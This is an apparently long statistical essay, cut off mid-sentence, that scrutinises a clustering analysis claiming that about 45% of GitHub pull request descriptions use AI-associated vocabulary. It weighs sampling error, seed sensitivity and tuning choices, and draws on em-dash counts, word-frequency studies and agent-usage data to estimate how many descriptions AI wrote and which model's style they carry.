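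Suppose 100 descriptions each take 40% of their words from a new vocabulary and 60% from an old one, and k-means draws the boundary halfway. K-means puts all 100 in the old group, so the new group's share is zero. A topic model would give the new vocabulary a 40% share. If every writer then moves to 60% new vocabulary, the share under k-means jumps to 100%, while the topic model's figure rises only to 60%. Real descriptions vary much more than this, so the k-means share would rise more gradually, but a gradual change in how people mix their own words with an agent's could still look steeper in Abraham's chart than it was.

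A topic model would not directly give a share of pull requests, though. Its 40% is a share of the vocabulary across all the descriptions. In a set of 100 descriptions, it could come from 40 written entirely in the new style or from all 100 containing some of it. To count the pull requests that use the style, someone would have to decide how much of it a description must contain.

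## Testing how far the 45% depends on the method

The 45% comes from one sample of pull requests, which Abraham's program sorted using one random starting point and one choice of settings. A different sample would probably have changed the share slightly, but a different starting point or different settings could have changed it a lot. The README passage that Gruber quoted gives no range for the 45%, so the figure looked more precise than it was.

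### Sampling error

The last four weeks contain about 2,260 descriptions. If these were independent random draws, the usual formula for the standard error of a share p among n descriptions would apply:

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.45 × 0.55 / 2,260 ) ≈ 0.0105

A 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.1 percentage points, so the share would lie between roughly 43% and 47%.

The draws aren't independent, though, because they come from 28 short bursts, one a day, with about 81 usable descriptions in each. Survey statisticians allow for similarity within a burst by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of descriptions per burst and ρ measures how much more alike two descriptions from the same burst are than two from different days. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if the descriptions in each burst are either all in a given group or all outside it.

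Even a ρ of 0.05 makes the multiplier about 5, so the 2,260 descriptions carry as much information as 450 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.6 points.

Anyone with the data can check this by calculating the growing group's share for each of the 28 days. Chance alone would give those daily shares a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If the actual standard deviation were 12 points, the margin of error on the four-week figure would be about 4.4 points. Some of the extra variation might come from differences between weekdays and weekends, which aren't sampling error, so comparing Mondays with Mondays would be fairer.

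In any case, sampling error can't explain a rise from 1.0% to 45%.

### Thirty-two starting points

Abraham ran the program 32 times with different random seeds. The growing group's share of the last four weeks ranged from 36.3% to 63.8%, with a median of 45.5%.

The published figure is therefore a typical result, not the most dramatic one. But the range is 27.5 points wide, so the choice of seed affects the figure much more than sampling error does. Testing more seeds could widen the range but not narrow it.

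Some of the 32 runs may have stopped at poor groupings. The usual remedy is to compare the total divergence at the end of each run and keep the run with the lowest total. If the best few runs all give a share near 45%, most of the spread comes from runs that stopped at poor groupings. If runs with almost equal totals give shares of 36% and 64%, the word counts can't determine the share, even with more computation.

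The runs differ much less in the shape of the rise. Their weekly curves correlate at 0.991, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Correlation is unaffected by proportional differences in height, so two runs would correlate perfectly even if one's curve were 1.76 times as high as the other's every week, which is the ratio of 63.8 to 36.3.

Any two curves that climb over the same 84 weeks will correlate strongly, so a correlation of 0.991 is a little less impressive than it looks. For example, a straight line rising from zero and a curve that grows with the square of elapsed time correlate at 0.968, even though halfway through the period the line has reached half its final height and the curve only a quarter. A stricter check would compare the weeks in which each run's curve reaches half its final height.

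Agreement on which descriptions belong together is weaker. Abraham scored it with F1, which measures how far two sets overlap:

F1 = 2 × (members in both sets) / (size of first set + size of second set)

It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It also equals the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the second set that is also in the first) and recall (the fraction of the first set that is also in the second).

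The average F1 was 0.770, and the lowest was 0.46. If two runs each put 1,000 descriptions in a group, an F1 of 0.770 means that 770 of them are the same, and an F1 of 0.46 means that 460 are. Even the lowest score is better than chance. The growing group has about 21% of the corpus's words, and if it also has about a fifth of the descriptions, two random sets of that size would have an F1 of about 0.2.

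Some of the disagreement comes from the difference in group size. Even if a group with 36.3% of the recent descriptions lay entirely inside one with 63.8%, the F1 for those weeks would be only 0.73. A score of 0.46 is harder to explain by size, because either one set is more than three times as large as the other or each run includes descriptions that the other leaves out.

The estimated timing of the rise can be more reliable than the estimated share. Suppose, for example, that 35% of recent descriptions are full of words like "load-bearing" and "plainly", and another 30% are smooth English prose with only a few such words. Depending on the seed, the program puts the second kind in the growing group, in some other group, or partly in each, so the share can be anywhere from 35% to 65%. If both kinds were rare at the start of 2025 and spread together, every run will still show the rise in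 the same months.

If smooth prose had already been common in January 2025, the runs with the highest final share would also start well above 1%. Comparing where the 32 curves start would therefore help show what the larger versions of the group contain. A rise from 1% to 64% means that the group includes more of the new vocabulary, whereas a run that starts at 20% and reaches the same share has mixed that vocabulary with an older style.

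### A planted pattern

Abraham also tested the method on synthetic data in which he had planted a pattern that rose to 35% of the texts. Nobody knows the true share in real pull requests, but with synthetic data the program's error can be measured as the difference between its estimate and 35%. The test can also reveal a programming mistake or a tendency to detect new vocabulary too late.

However, an accurate total is not enough, because the program can get the share right while misassigning many individual texts if its errors in each direction balance. Suppose 35 of 100 texts are planted, and the program finds 28 of them but adds 7 that don't belong. It reports the correct share, 35%, although a fifth of its group is wrong. The F1 between its group and the planted one is 0.8, close to the average agreement between Abraham's runs on real data. In the real corpus, the errors may not balance.

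Synthetic texts can also be too easy a test. If their words are drawn independently from fixed profiles, they fit the assumption behind KL divergence perfectly, whereas real descriptions contain pasted error messages, half-finished templates and paragraphs by two writers.

Another useful test would be to run the same program on 84 weeks from before coding agents, such as most of 2019 and 2020. Programming changed then too, as people adopted new libraries and tools, and one of the eight groups would have grown faster than the others. If the fastest went from 10% to 14%, a rise to 45% is far larger than ordinary growth. A rise from 1% to 20% would instead show that changes of subject can produce much of what Abraham saw.

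### What the other groups collect

Another Hacker News reader also saw little natural English outside the growing group. This reader found, in the groups that had shrunk, what seemed to be usernames, repository names and the names of branches (separate lines of work within a project). The reader concluded that the average description had barely been English until AI started writing real sentences, and welcomed the change.

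Lists of distinctive words exaggerate that contrast. A username that appears in only one group ranks near the top, even if it makes up a tiny part of the text. Words such as "the", "when" and "should" are common in every group that contains English, so they rank low everywhere. A group can therefore have a list full of usernames and still consist mostly of readable sentences.

Still, one group consisted of Spanish and French and several others of particular technologies, so the program may have had few groups left for general English prose. Agents tend to write in full sentences even about small changes, and the program may have put some of those descriptions in the growing group because they looked like prose rather than because they used the group's characteristic words. These could be the borderline descriptions that move between groups when the seed changes.

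One reader suggested sorting by English words only, which would remove most of the command-line options and usernames. It would also help to recalculate the growing group's share for each month using only English descriptions of similar length, such as 80 to 150 words. If the share still rises steeply, longer prose doesn't explain the increase. If the share was already high in early 2025 among these descriptions, much of the overall rise comes from people posting longer text.

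### Eight groups and one famous word

Abraham chose the number of groups and the minimum word frequency after looking at the results. He settled on eight groups because that put "load-bearing" first among the growing group's distinctive words. When a reader asked about the number of groups, he replied that there was "no reason for 8 clusters".

The two accounts are compatible. Nothing about pull requests implies that there are eight ways to write one, so in that sense there was no reason for the number. But he did have a reason to prefer eight to seven or nine, and a reader who saw only the reply would not learn that the ranking had guided his choice.

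Choosing the settings this way is open to the charge of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Abraham picked the settings to produce a ranking with "load-bearing" at the top, so its position is weak evidence that the method works. One Hacker News reader called the ranking "Texas Sharpshooter-ish" but also argued that the method must work, because everyone already knew "load-bearing" as a Claude word and it came first. That would have been a good argument if Abraham had fixed his settings in advance.

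The minimum frequency could affect the ranking. A word with 30 uses, all inside the group, would have an infinite ratio and rank above "load-bearing", which has three uses outside it. A minimum of 45 uses excludes that word. Raising the minimum removes more of these rare words until a better-known word ranks first. Words near the threshold are so rare that dropping a few of them should change the ranking much more than it changes the 45% figure.

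The number of groups can change the share. A single group would have a share of 100%, while with fifty groups the program might split the new vocabulary among several, each with a much smaller share. Choosing eight groups based on one word's rank may have accidentally raised or lowered the growing group's share.

The method is much less likely to explain the rise. Abraham tuned the settings to one word's rank, not to growth, and the program didn't use dates. He did single out the fastest-growing of the eight groups, but that selection can't produce anything close to the group's gain of 44 percentage points between the first and last four weeks. If all eight groups had constant shares of about 12.5%, sampling error would make the fastest-growing one appear to gain about 1.4 points over the same period. Allowing for similar descriptions within each day's burst, with a ρ of 0.05, raises that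 to about 3 points.

Tuning for "load-bearing" also doesn't explain why "plainly", "quietly" and "outright" ended up in the same group. Abraham didn't choose the settings to promote those words, yet readers who used coding agents recognised them.

The cleanest test would be to keep the August vocabulary and the eight August profiles fixed, then assign pull request descriptions from later months to the nearest profile. No choice made in August could have been fitted to those descriptions. Abraham's daily updates don't quite do this, because they can change the profiles each time.

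### Ten times as many descriptions

Abraham enlarged the sample to 1,000 pull requests a day, which gave him over 460,000 descriptions and more than 50 million words. He also increased the number of groups to ten. The growing group's share stayed above 40%.

This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on having exactly eight groups or on the particular 100 pull requests that came first each day. About nine in ten of the descriptions were new, and the rest were probably repeats, because the date still determines which five-minute window the program searches.

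The larger sample has about 780 descriptions per day instead of 81, but it reduces sampling error less than that increase suggests because the latest four weeks still cover only 28 short periods.

| Similarity within a day (ρ) | Margin with 100 a day | Margin with 1,000 a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | ±2.1 points | ±0.7 points |
| 0.02 | ±3.3 points | ±2.7 points |
| 0.05 | ±4.6 points | ±4.2 points |

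These margins assume a share of 45% and a constant ρ. ρ would probably fall somewhat, because 1,000 pull requests take about three minutes to arrive, so one script makes up less of the sample.

Abraham changed the sample size and the number of groups together, so a small drop in the share could come from either. The frequency thresholds may also have become looser. A word that 17 accounts use in the first corpus would probably be used by more than 20 in a corpus ten times as large, even if it were no more popular. This may have happened to "pullrequest", which the account threshold had kept out of the August vocabulary. A reader browsing the updated page found it among the top words of one group, just ahead of the apparent usernames. The thresholds would have to grow with the corpus to keep the selection equally strict.

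### Em dashes

Abraham counted em dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with AI writing, and found that they rose from 0.2 to 132.4 per 10,000 words. This count doesn't use the program's sorting of descriptions into groups by their words, so it doesn't depend on the seed, the number of groups or the rank of "load-bearing".

Dividing the two rates gives a rise of about 660 times, but the first rate is based on very few dashes. If it covers four weeks, with 2,260 descriptions of average length, that is about 240,000 words, and 0.2 dashes per 10,000 words comes to roughly five dashes. A 95% interval for a count of five runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true increase could be from 270 to nearly 2,000 times. If descriptions were shorter in early 2025, there were even fewer dashes, and one person who used them often could have doubled the baseline.

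The later rate is much more reliable, because one em dash for every 76 words means about 3,200 in a sample of the same size. They may be unevenly distributed, since one very long description can contain dozens, and Abraham's rate gives long texts more weight than the 45% figure does. The proportion of descriptions with at least one em dash would be easier to compare with the growing group's share.

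Because the em dash baseline is so close to zero, it is also worth checking the raw text to confirm that the program read the character the same way throughout the corpus, particularly after the trouble with GH Archive. Programmers usually type a plain hyphen because keyboards have no em dash key, which may fully explain the low baseline, but pasted release notes and text from earlier chatbots should have contributed a few em dashes.

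### Spine, seam and lane

Wayne's word counts are the best outside check on the timing, because he used a different method, searched all public pull requests and counted words that weren't used to choose Abraham's settings. He found a twentyfold rise in "spine". Dividing by the growth in pull requests, about 1.5 times, leaves a rise of roughly 13 times per pull request. The same division gives comparable figures for the other words he counted.

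| Word in title | Titles in 2026, relative to 2025 | Increase per pull request |
|---|---:|---:|
| lane | 30 times | 20 times |
| spine | 20 times | 13 times |
| seam | 20 times | 13 times |
| truth | 15 times | 10 times |
| ladder | 10 times | 7 times |
| proof | 8 times | 5 times |

The use of "proof" may have grown less partly because the word was already common, for instance in the cryptocurrency term "proof of work". Its growth is also harder to attribute to a change in style, because programmers have become more interested in proving mathematically that their code is correct.

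Use of "spine" grew by about half in each of February, March and April, then doubled in both May and June, an increase of about 13 times in five months. This fits the summary that hrbrmstr passed on, in which Abraham's growing group appeared in 2026. It also shows that the new vocabulary isn't limited to Abraham's small sample.

Wayne's counts have weaknesses that Abraham's filters were meant to remove. He didn't limit the number of pull requests per author, so one account could supply thousands of titles. Wayne jokes about this possibility and says he will ignore it. Counting the different accounts behind the 17,000 "spine" titles would show whether it happened. A single prolific account is unlikely to explain the similar increases for several unrelated words, though one busy organisation could use more than one of those words.

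His figures for "gate" are also inconsistent. He puts it at one title in 300, but the 700,000 titles he reports would be about one in 160 of the 110 million pull requests. Either figure would make "gate" far more common than "spine", which appears in about one title in 6,500. At that rate, Abraham's 2,260 recent pull requests would probably include at most one with "spine" in the title.

These counts support a rapid spread of new vocabulary in 2026, but the words are too rare to show how large the growing group is. A twentyfold rise in a very rare word is compatible with a group of 20%, 45% or 60%.

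GitHub's own records provide another check on the timing, one that doesn't depend on vocabulary. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes record activity as developers build with agents. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to above 40% in September. The similarity to 45% is partly a coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things. Abraham removed many pull requests that agents had posted from their own accounts, and his program could put agents' text in any of its groups.

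## Working out how many descriptions AI wrote

A description may be in the growing group because an AI system wrote it and a person posted it, or because a person wrote it using words that had spread from AI. Both probably happen, and the 45% figure would be the same whatever the mix. Abraham acknowledged that his data includes no direct observation of an assistant writing a description.

Another possible cause of the rise from 1.0% is that newer AI models write differently from older ones. Some people were already using AI for descriptions before 2025. If AI wrote 30% of descriptions at the start of that year, in an older style that matched the growing group only 2% of the time, those texts would have added only 0.6 percentage points to the group's share. Newer models could then have raised the share steeply even if nobody used AI more often, so the group may have grown much faster than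 AI writing did.

### From the group's share to AI's share

A short formula connects the two shares:

s = a·p + (1 − a)·q

Here s is the growing group's share of all descriptions and a is the share that AI wrote. The chance that an AI-written description lands in the group is p, and the chance that a human-written one does is q. The first term covers AI's descriptions in the group and the second covers people's. Solving for a gives:

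a = (s − q) / (p − q)

If s is 45%, p is 80% and q is 1%, then a is 0.44 / 0.79, or about 56%. This is higher than the group's 45% share because a fifth of AI's descriptions are in other groups, and people wrote almost none of the descriptions in this one. If p is 70% and q is 30%, then a is 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%, and descriptions written by people account for about 19 of the 45 percentage points.

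The table gives AI's share for other combinations.

| Chance that a human-written description lands in the group (q) | AI's share if p = 60% | AI's share if p = 80% | AI's share if p = 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 75% | 56% | 47% |
| 5% | 73% | 53% | 44% |
| 10% | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 23% |

Until p and q are measured, the 45% figure can't be treated as a minimum or maximum for the share of descriptions AI wrote. The true share is higher if AI-written descriptions outside the group outnumber human-written descriptions inside it, and lower if the opposite is true.

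p could well be low, because it is an average over every AI tool that people use. If half of the AI-written descriptions come from tools whose text falls in the group 90% of the time, and half from tools whose text does so 30% of the time, p is 60%. With q at 1%, AI would then have written about three-quarters of all descriptions.

At the start of 2025, only 1.0% of all descriptions fell into the group, so q was at most 2% if people wrote at least half of the descriptions. If q stayed that low, AI must have written at least 44% of the recent descriptions, since p can't exceed 100%. AI's share could be much lower only if the descriptions people wrote themselves changed a great deal in about a year and a half, either because programmers changed their habits or because different people were writing.

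All three numbers on the right-hand side of the second formula have to come from the same run of the program, because the group's size varies with the random seed. A run that produces a larger group will probably also put more of each kind of text in it, so combining the share from one run with p and q from another could give a badly wrong answer.

The formula also assumes that each description has a single author, but someone may write two sentences and let an agent add the rest, or ask a chatbot to translate a finished draft. For example, AI alone might write 40% of descriptions, people alone 40%, and people and AI together the other 20%. If 80% of the AI-only descriptions, 2.5% of the human-only ones and 60% of the joint ones fall in the group, the group's share is 45%. "AI wrote 40%" and "AI helped to write 60%" would both be correct, so anyone giving an estimate has to specify whether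 it includes joint descriptions.

### Whether people have picked up the words

The best evidence on q comes from speech, because someone in an unscripted conversation can't paste in a chatbot's text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined whether speakers had adopted words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts. The researchers trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech and dropped episodes that sounded scripted.

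The researchers estimated how often people would have said words like "delve" without ChatGPT. They compared each word with a group of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, weighted so that the group's combined use matched the word's use over time before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The increase was about 9% in a sample across all subjects, and sports podcasts showed a slight decrease.

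Other words besides "delve" also became more common in speech. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 did so, and the typical peak was about 50% above the comparison. When the researchers repeated the test as if ChatGPT had been released in various earlier months, they found no such acceleration.

These effects are real but much smaller than the changes on GitHub. A 50% increase would turn two uses of a word into three, whereas Wayne's count implies that "spine" became 13 times as common per pull request in five months. "Delve" took about a year and a half to reach its peak in podcasts. A change as fast as that of "spine" is easier to explain by new models and growing use of agents than by programmers slowly changing their habits.

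Small changes in many words can add up, though, because a description usually needs more than one of the group's words to be placed in the group. As a rough and fairly generous calculation, suppose a human-written description needs five such words, and people come to use each of them 50% more often, independently of the others. The number of matches would grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, raising q from 1% to 7.6%. With p at 80%, AI would still have written about 52% of the descriptions.

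The same study includes an experiment with a much larger effect. Its 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two names for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The researchers chose at random which name each participant saw. While playing, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of their spoken descriptions and the alternative in 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

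The podcasts are a better guide than the experiment to what people do over months when they can choose what to talk about. The experiment found a larger effect, with people using a word two and a half times as often (58% against 23%) rather than 50% more. If that held for each of five words, the calculation above would give a factor of nearly 100, enough to explain almost any value of q. But the experiment tested people within minutes, and the game required them to name an object for which they already knew both words. Someone describing a bug fix doesn't have to say which part is "load-bearing" and can easily leave the thought out.

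They may still understate the effect on programmers, some of whom read an agent's output all day. One commenter on Abraham's project said "seam" had become the standard word at their workplace for a boundary between systems and now appeared in descriptions of people's roles. Asking programmers whether they have picked up such words probably wouldn't reveal much, because only 15 of the 496 participants in the experiment noticed the chatbot's pattern.

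People also avoid words once they associate them with AI. Use of "delve" eventually fell to 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample covering all subjects. "Load-bearing" was already a joke by July 2026, and another commenter described rewriting sentences to avoid sounding like Claude. Such avoidance would lower q for the best-known words, but probably not for inconspicuous ones like "nothing" and "worse".

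A q of 5% or 10% therefore seems possible, but for q to be 30%, people's writing would have to have changed far more than their speech did in the podcasts. If q is 10% or less, AI wrote at least 39% of the descriptions, even if every AI-written description was in the group.

### Excess words in research papers

Researchers faced the same problem with scientific writing several years earlier. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues studied over 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024). For each word, they compared the proportion of 2024 abstracts that contained it with the proportion projected from the 2021 and 2022 trend. Estimates of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic use a similar method, comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

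"Potential", for instance, appeared in 4.5 percentage points more of the 2024 abstracts than the trend predicted. If people didn't change their own vocabulary, AI must have worked on at least 4.5% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contained any of 222 rarer style words raised this minimum to about 11%, and a separate set of ten common words gave almost the same result. The overall minimum for 2024 abstracts was 10% in an early version of the study and 13.5% in the published version.

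Kobak and colleagues also checked what kind of words had spread. The pandemic had made many words more common in abstracts, but nearly all were about the subject, such as "respiratory". The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any topic. The same check would be useful on GitHub, where the name of a new programming tool can become common without any change in writing style.

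The method gives only a minimum because an AI-assisted abstract may contain none of the chosen words, or may contain one that its author would have used anyway. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) corrected for the second problem with the same formula that connects Abraham's group to AI's share. They used the word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. The difference is 17 points, but AI could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. The minimum is therefore 17 / 67, or about 25%.

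They then looked for sets of words common enough that nearly every AI-assisted abstract would contain at least one of the words. That brings p close to 100%, so the minimum becomes an estimate of the actual share. In tests on simulated data with a known answer, the method was never off by more than two percentage points. The estimated share was 31% for abstracts from 2024, more than twice the earlier minimum, and 68% for those from December 2025. For full papers from that month, it was 89%.

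These percentages include any text whose wording AI changed, even through light editing, so they tend to be higher for longer texts. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 54% of complete methods sections in December 2025, but in only 32% of 255-word extracts from them. Half of Abraham's descriptions have 65 words or fewer, so they are even less likely to contain a word that suggests AI use.

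Applying the method to GitHub would require descriptions from before chatbots were common, but Abraham's corpus begins in 2025. Single words wouldn't help much either, because "load-bearing" is so rare that the minimum it gives for AI's share could be no higher than about 4%. Em dashes, which were almost absent at the start of 2025, could give a higher minimum. It would be the proportion of recent descriptions with at least one em dash, provided that people haven't started typing em dashes themselves.

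### Pull requests with a declared AI author

Some programmers say they used AI, and some tools add a note automatically. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues searched GitHub in January 2025 for pull requests, commits and issues that mentioned ChatGPT or Copilot (*Developers and Generative AI*, 2026). They found nearly 1.2 million, but most of the mentions were not about how the text or code was written. Many came from projects that were building ChatGPT into their own products.

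The researchers kept only items with phrases that suggested real use, then read a sample. Even so, only 343 of the 728 ChatGPT items and 281 of the 933 Copilot items were genuine. Automatic notes were much more reliable. Copilot had added a standard line to 21,933 pull requests to mark descriptions it had generated. These descriptions are labelled data, meaning that their true author is known independently of their wording. But they are too old to give p for summer 2026, because the models have changed so much since.

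Declared use is also a biased sample because, as Tufano and colleagues point out, it covers the cases in which developers are willing to disclose AI's help. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) also note in *Agentic Much?* that Claude Code has a setting that turns off the traces it normally leaves in commits.

Researchers can badly undercount AI use if they look for only one kind of trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* identified 850,157 commits made with Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. A search for commits authored by the agent's own account found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others listed a person as the author and had a note about Claude in the commit message.

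Datasets of pull requests opened by agents have a similar problem. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used the best known of these, AIDev, to compare the work of agents and people. AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 from people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* shows that Codex opened 814,522 of the agents' pull requests and Claude Code only 5,137. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so an estimate of p from AIDev would mostly reflect how often Codex's descriptions from that period land in the growing group.

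Ogenrwot and Businge's comparison suggests that checking how closely a description matches its code would do little to show who wrote it. On a standard measure of shared words, where 1 means a perfect match, the average similarity between description and code was 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people.

### Estimates of AI's share on GitHub in 2026

The most direct estimate comes from GitHub, which can see activity that outsiders can't. It put the share above 40% for September 2026. According to EconoTimes, that amounts to 110 million pull requests that began with an agent's first draft, about six times as many as in March.

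This probably refers to the first draft of the change as a whole. A programmer can rewrite the agent's description before posting it, or write the code by hand and ask AI only for the description. The figure is also for September, and the share was presumably lower in August, when Abraham's corpus ended.

Most of those 110 million pull requests can't have been public, because Nakibly and Babo found 29.4 million new public issues and pull requests in September. Even if all of these had been pull requests drafted by agents, they would make up only 27% of GitHub's count. The 40% therefore mainly describes private repositories, which Abraham didn't sample. Companies may use agents more or less than people who work in public.

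Amplifying, which tracks the pull requests of individual agents, gives a figure closer to the one from Abraham's sample. Between May 11 and August 26, 2026, it attributed an average of 71,034 pull requests per weekday to Claude Code and 23,142 to Codex. The average across all agents is about 108,000 a day after adding Cursor, Google's Jules, Copilot and Devin and allowing for slightly lower numbers at weekends. That is 24% of the 450,000 public pull requests a day that Wayne's count implies for the first eight months of the year. The daily total was probably higher by summer, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

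Amplifying has exact counts for Copilot, Jules and Devin, because these agents are visible through their own bots or workflows. It estimates the numbers for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor from pull requests where the agent's use is disclosed, so it can miss text that somebody posted without disclosing the agent.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor together account for about 98,000 pull requests a day, or roughly a quarter of the public pull requests left after Abraham's name filter. If AI had written only that quarter, at least 27% of the descriptions written by people would have to be in the growing group. Podcast speakers' vocabulary changed far less than that, so AI probably also wrote many descriptions in which its use was not declared.

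Other studies count commits or whole projects, which gives very different percentages. The newest data in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* covers projects with at least one commit that the paper could attribute to AI. Excluding ordinary bots, AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% of those projects' activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 established projects for signs of coding agents, including the instruction files that programmers write for agents to read. They found signs in 22% to 29% of projects in February 2026, up from 15% to 19% the previous October. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues then repeated the search on 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found signs in 72% to 76% of them (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026).

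| Source | What it counts | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| EconoTimes, from GitHub's data | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft, mostly private | September 2026 | over 40% |
| Amplifying, divided by Wayne's average | Public pull requests linked to six agents | May to August 2026 | about 24% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits with AI traces, in projects with at least one | March 2026 | 6.7% |
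| Robbes and colleagues, established projects | Projects with any trace of an agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Robbes and colleagues, new projects | Projects with any trace of an agent | April 2026 | 72–76% |

These figures can both be true. If 100 projects have 100 commits each, and an agent made five of the commits in each of 70 projects and none in the other 30, then 70% of projects use agents but only 3.5% of commits come from them. The new projects are also an unusual group. All had at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and 100 commits, and many were tools for working with AI. Their median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30%, compared with 10% in the older projects.

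None of these sources measures who wrote the description. GitHub's figure comes closest, because agents usually draft a description along with the code, but it covers a later month and a mostly different set of repositories. Given how much AI text goes undeclared, all of the sources are consistent with AI having written about 50% of the descriptions in Abraham's sample, but also with 40% or 60%.

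### A labelled sample that could settle it

The simplest method would be to draw 1,000 descriptions at random from the last four weeks of Abraham's data and find out who wrote each one. That would give AI's share to within about three percentage points, without any formula. In practice, many authors wouldn't reply when asked, and those who let an agent write everything might be the least likely to answer. Some would also understate AI's part, as Holzwarth and colleagues suspect some scientists do in surveys.

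It would be easier to recruit programmers who agree to record how they write their descriptions. Logs from their coding agents would show what the agent drafted and whether the programmer changed it before posting. For human-written descriptions, an editor that records typing would exclude pasted text, though not text retyped from another screen. The programmers should use their usual tools on their usual work, because text that researchers generate for the purpose can be misleading. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that estimated AI's share of the same computer-science abstracts at 35% and 18%, using different prompts and models to imitate AI-assisted writing.

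Both sets should come from public pull requests in July and August 2026 and pass through Abraham's filters. The program would assign each description to the nearest of the eight August profiles, without recalculating the profiles. Any automatic note such as "Generated with Claude Code" has to be removed before this step. Otherwise the note could affect which group the description is assigned to, and the resulting p would not apply to AI-written descriptions without a note.

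The human set is harder to get right, because many pull requests without a declared agent still contain AI text. If the true values were 80% for p and 1% for q, but AI wrote a fifth of a set drawn from them, the measured q would be 16.8%. The formula would then put AI's share at about 45% instead of the correct 56%. Teams that ban AI-written descriptions, as Kenton Varda's did, would be a better source, although people can break the rule and such teams may write differently from everyone else.

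Descriptions written before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would be a valuable second set of human writing. Programmers then had almost no access to AI that could write descriptions, so the proportion that falls in the growing group shows how often ordinary human writing matches it. If that proportion is 1%, and it is 6% among verified human descriptions from 2026, the share of human descriptions that match the group has risen by five percentage points. Some of that rise could come from new subjects or new programmers, which researchers could check by comparing old and new descriptions by the same people.

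The estimate of p would be wrong if most of the labelled AI text came from one agent but most of the AI text on GitHub came from others. To avoid this, researchers could measure p separately for each agent and weight the results by how much each is used. Descriptions that a person and an AI wrote together should have their own category.

About 500 descriptions of each kind would be enough for a useful answer. If p were 80% and q 1%, the margin of error on AI's share would be about four percentage points, or six if descriptions posted on the same day tend to resemble each other. If p were 70% and q 30%, it would be at least nine points, because the formula divides by the difference between p and q, and a smaller difference magnifies every error.

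## Tracing the vocabulary to a particular AI model

Even if a labelled sample showed how many descriptions AI wrote, it wouldn't show which AI wrote them. Abraham's title, *The load-bearing vocabulary of Claude*, implies that Claude wrote them, but he wrote in the Hacker News discussion, "I am NOT tracking Claude tics". He explained that he had only found that one vocabulary group was growing, and that tracking Claude would require labelled data.

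The title and the disclaimer differ by one inference, that the vocabulary comes from Claude. The program found the group of words, and readers linked it to Claude because they recognised its top word as one of Claude's. But a programmer who uses only Claude Code will recognise these words as Claude's even if a rival model uses them just as often.

Abraham tried using outside information, the release dates of AI models, in the abandoned version. If a new Claude model had changed the wording of pull requests, the growing group should have jumped soon after the release. But AI companies release models often. If there were twelve evenly spaced releases in the corpus's 84 weeks, one every seven weeks, a rise that began at a random time would have a 57% chance of starting within four weeks after a release. Programmers also take time to switch, which spreads out a real jump until it could fit several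 models.

### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

The most precisely dated evidence that the vocabulary comes from Claude concerns Opus 4.7. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic published *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, a guide to what was then its strongest generally available model. Ten days later, a user complained about "load-bearing" in issue #53454 on Claude Code's public bug tracker. According to *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026), one user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words from Opus 4.6 and 12.0 from Opus 4.7, a 24-fold increase. Users later reported the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and a Hacker News thread about how to stop it drew 229 comments.

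Jadhav says one person's count is weak evidence for the factor of 24, but considers the complaints consistent enough to leave no doubt that there was a jump. That seems right. If the Opus 4.6 figure came from 100,000 words, for example, it was based on only five uses.

The count also doesn't match usage in pull requests. At 12.0 per 10,000 words, the growing group's 1.05 million words would contain about 1,260 uses of "load-bearing", but they contain 98. Claude may use the word less in descriptions than in conversation, or programmers may delete it before posting because it is so well known. Much of the group's text may also come from older Claude models, other companies' models or people. The word is too rare in the corpus to determine which of these explanations is right, so counts of more common words from each model would be more useful.

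A single model release can't explain the whole rise either. Wayne's count of "spine" was already climbing in February, before Opus 4.7 was released, though it climbed faster in May and June.

Claude Code's popularity is better evidence. By Amplifying's count, it opened about three times as many public pull requests per weekday as Codex. Ignoring all other tools, Claude Code's share of the growing group would be:

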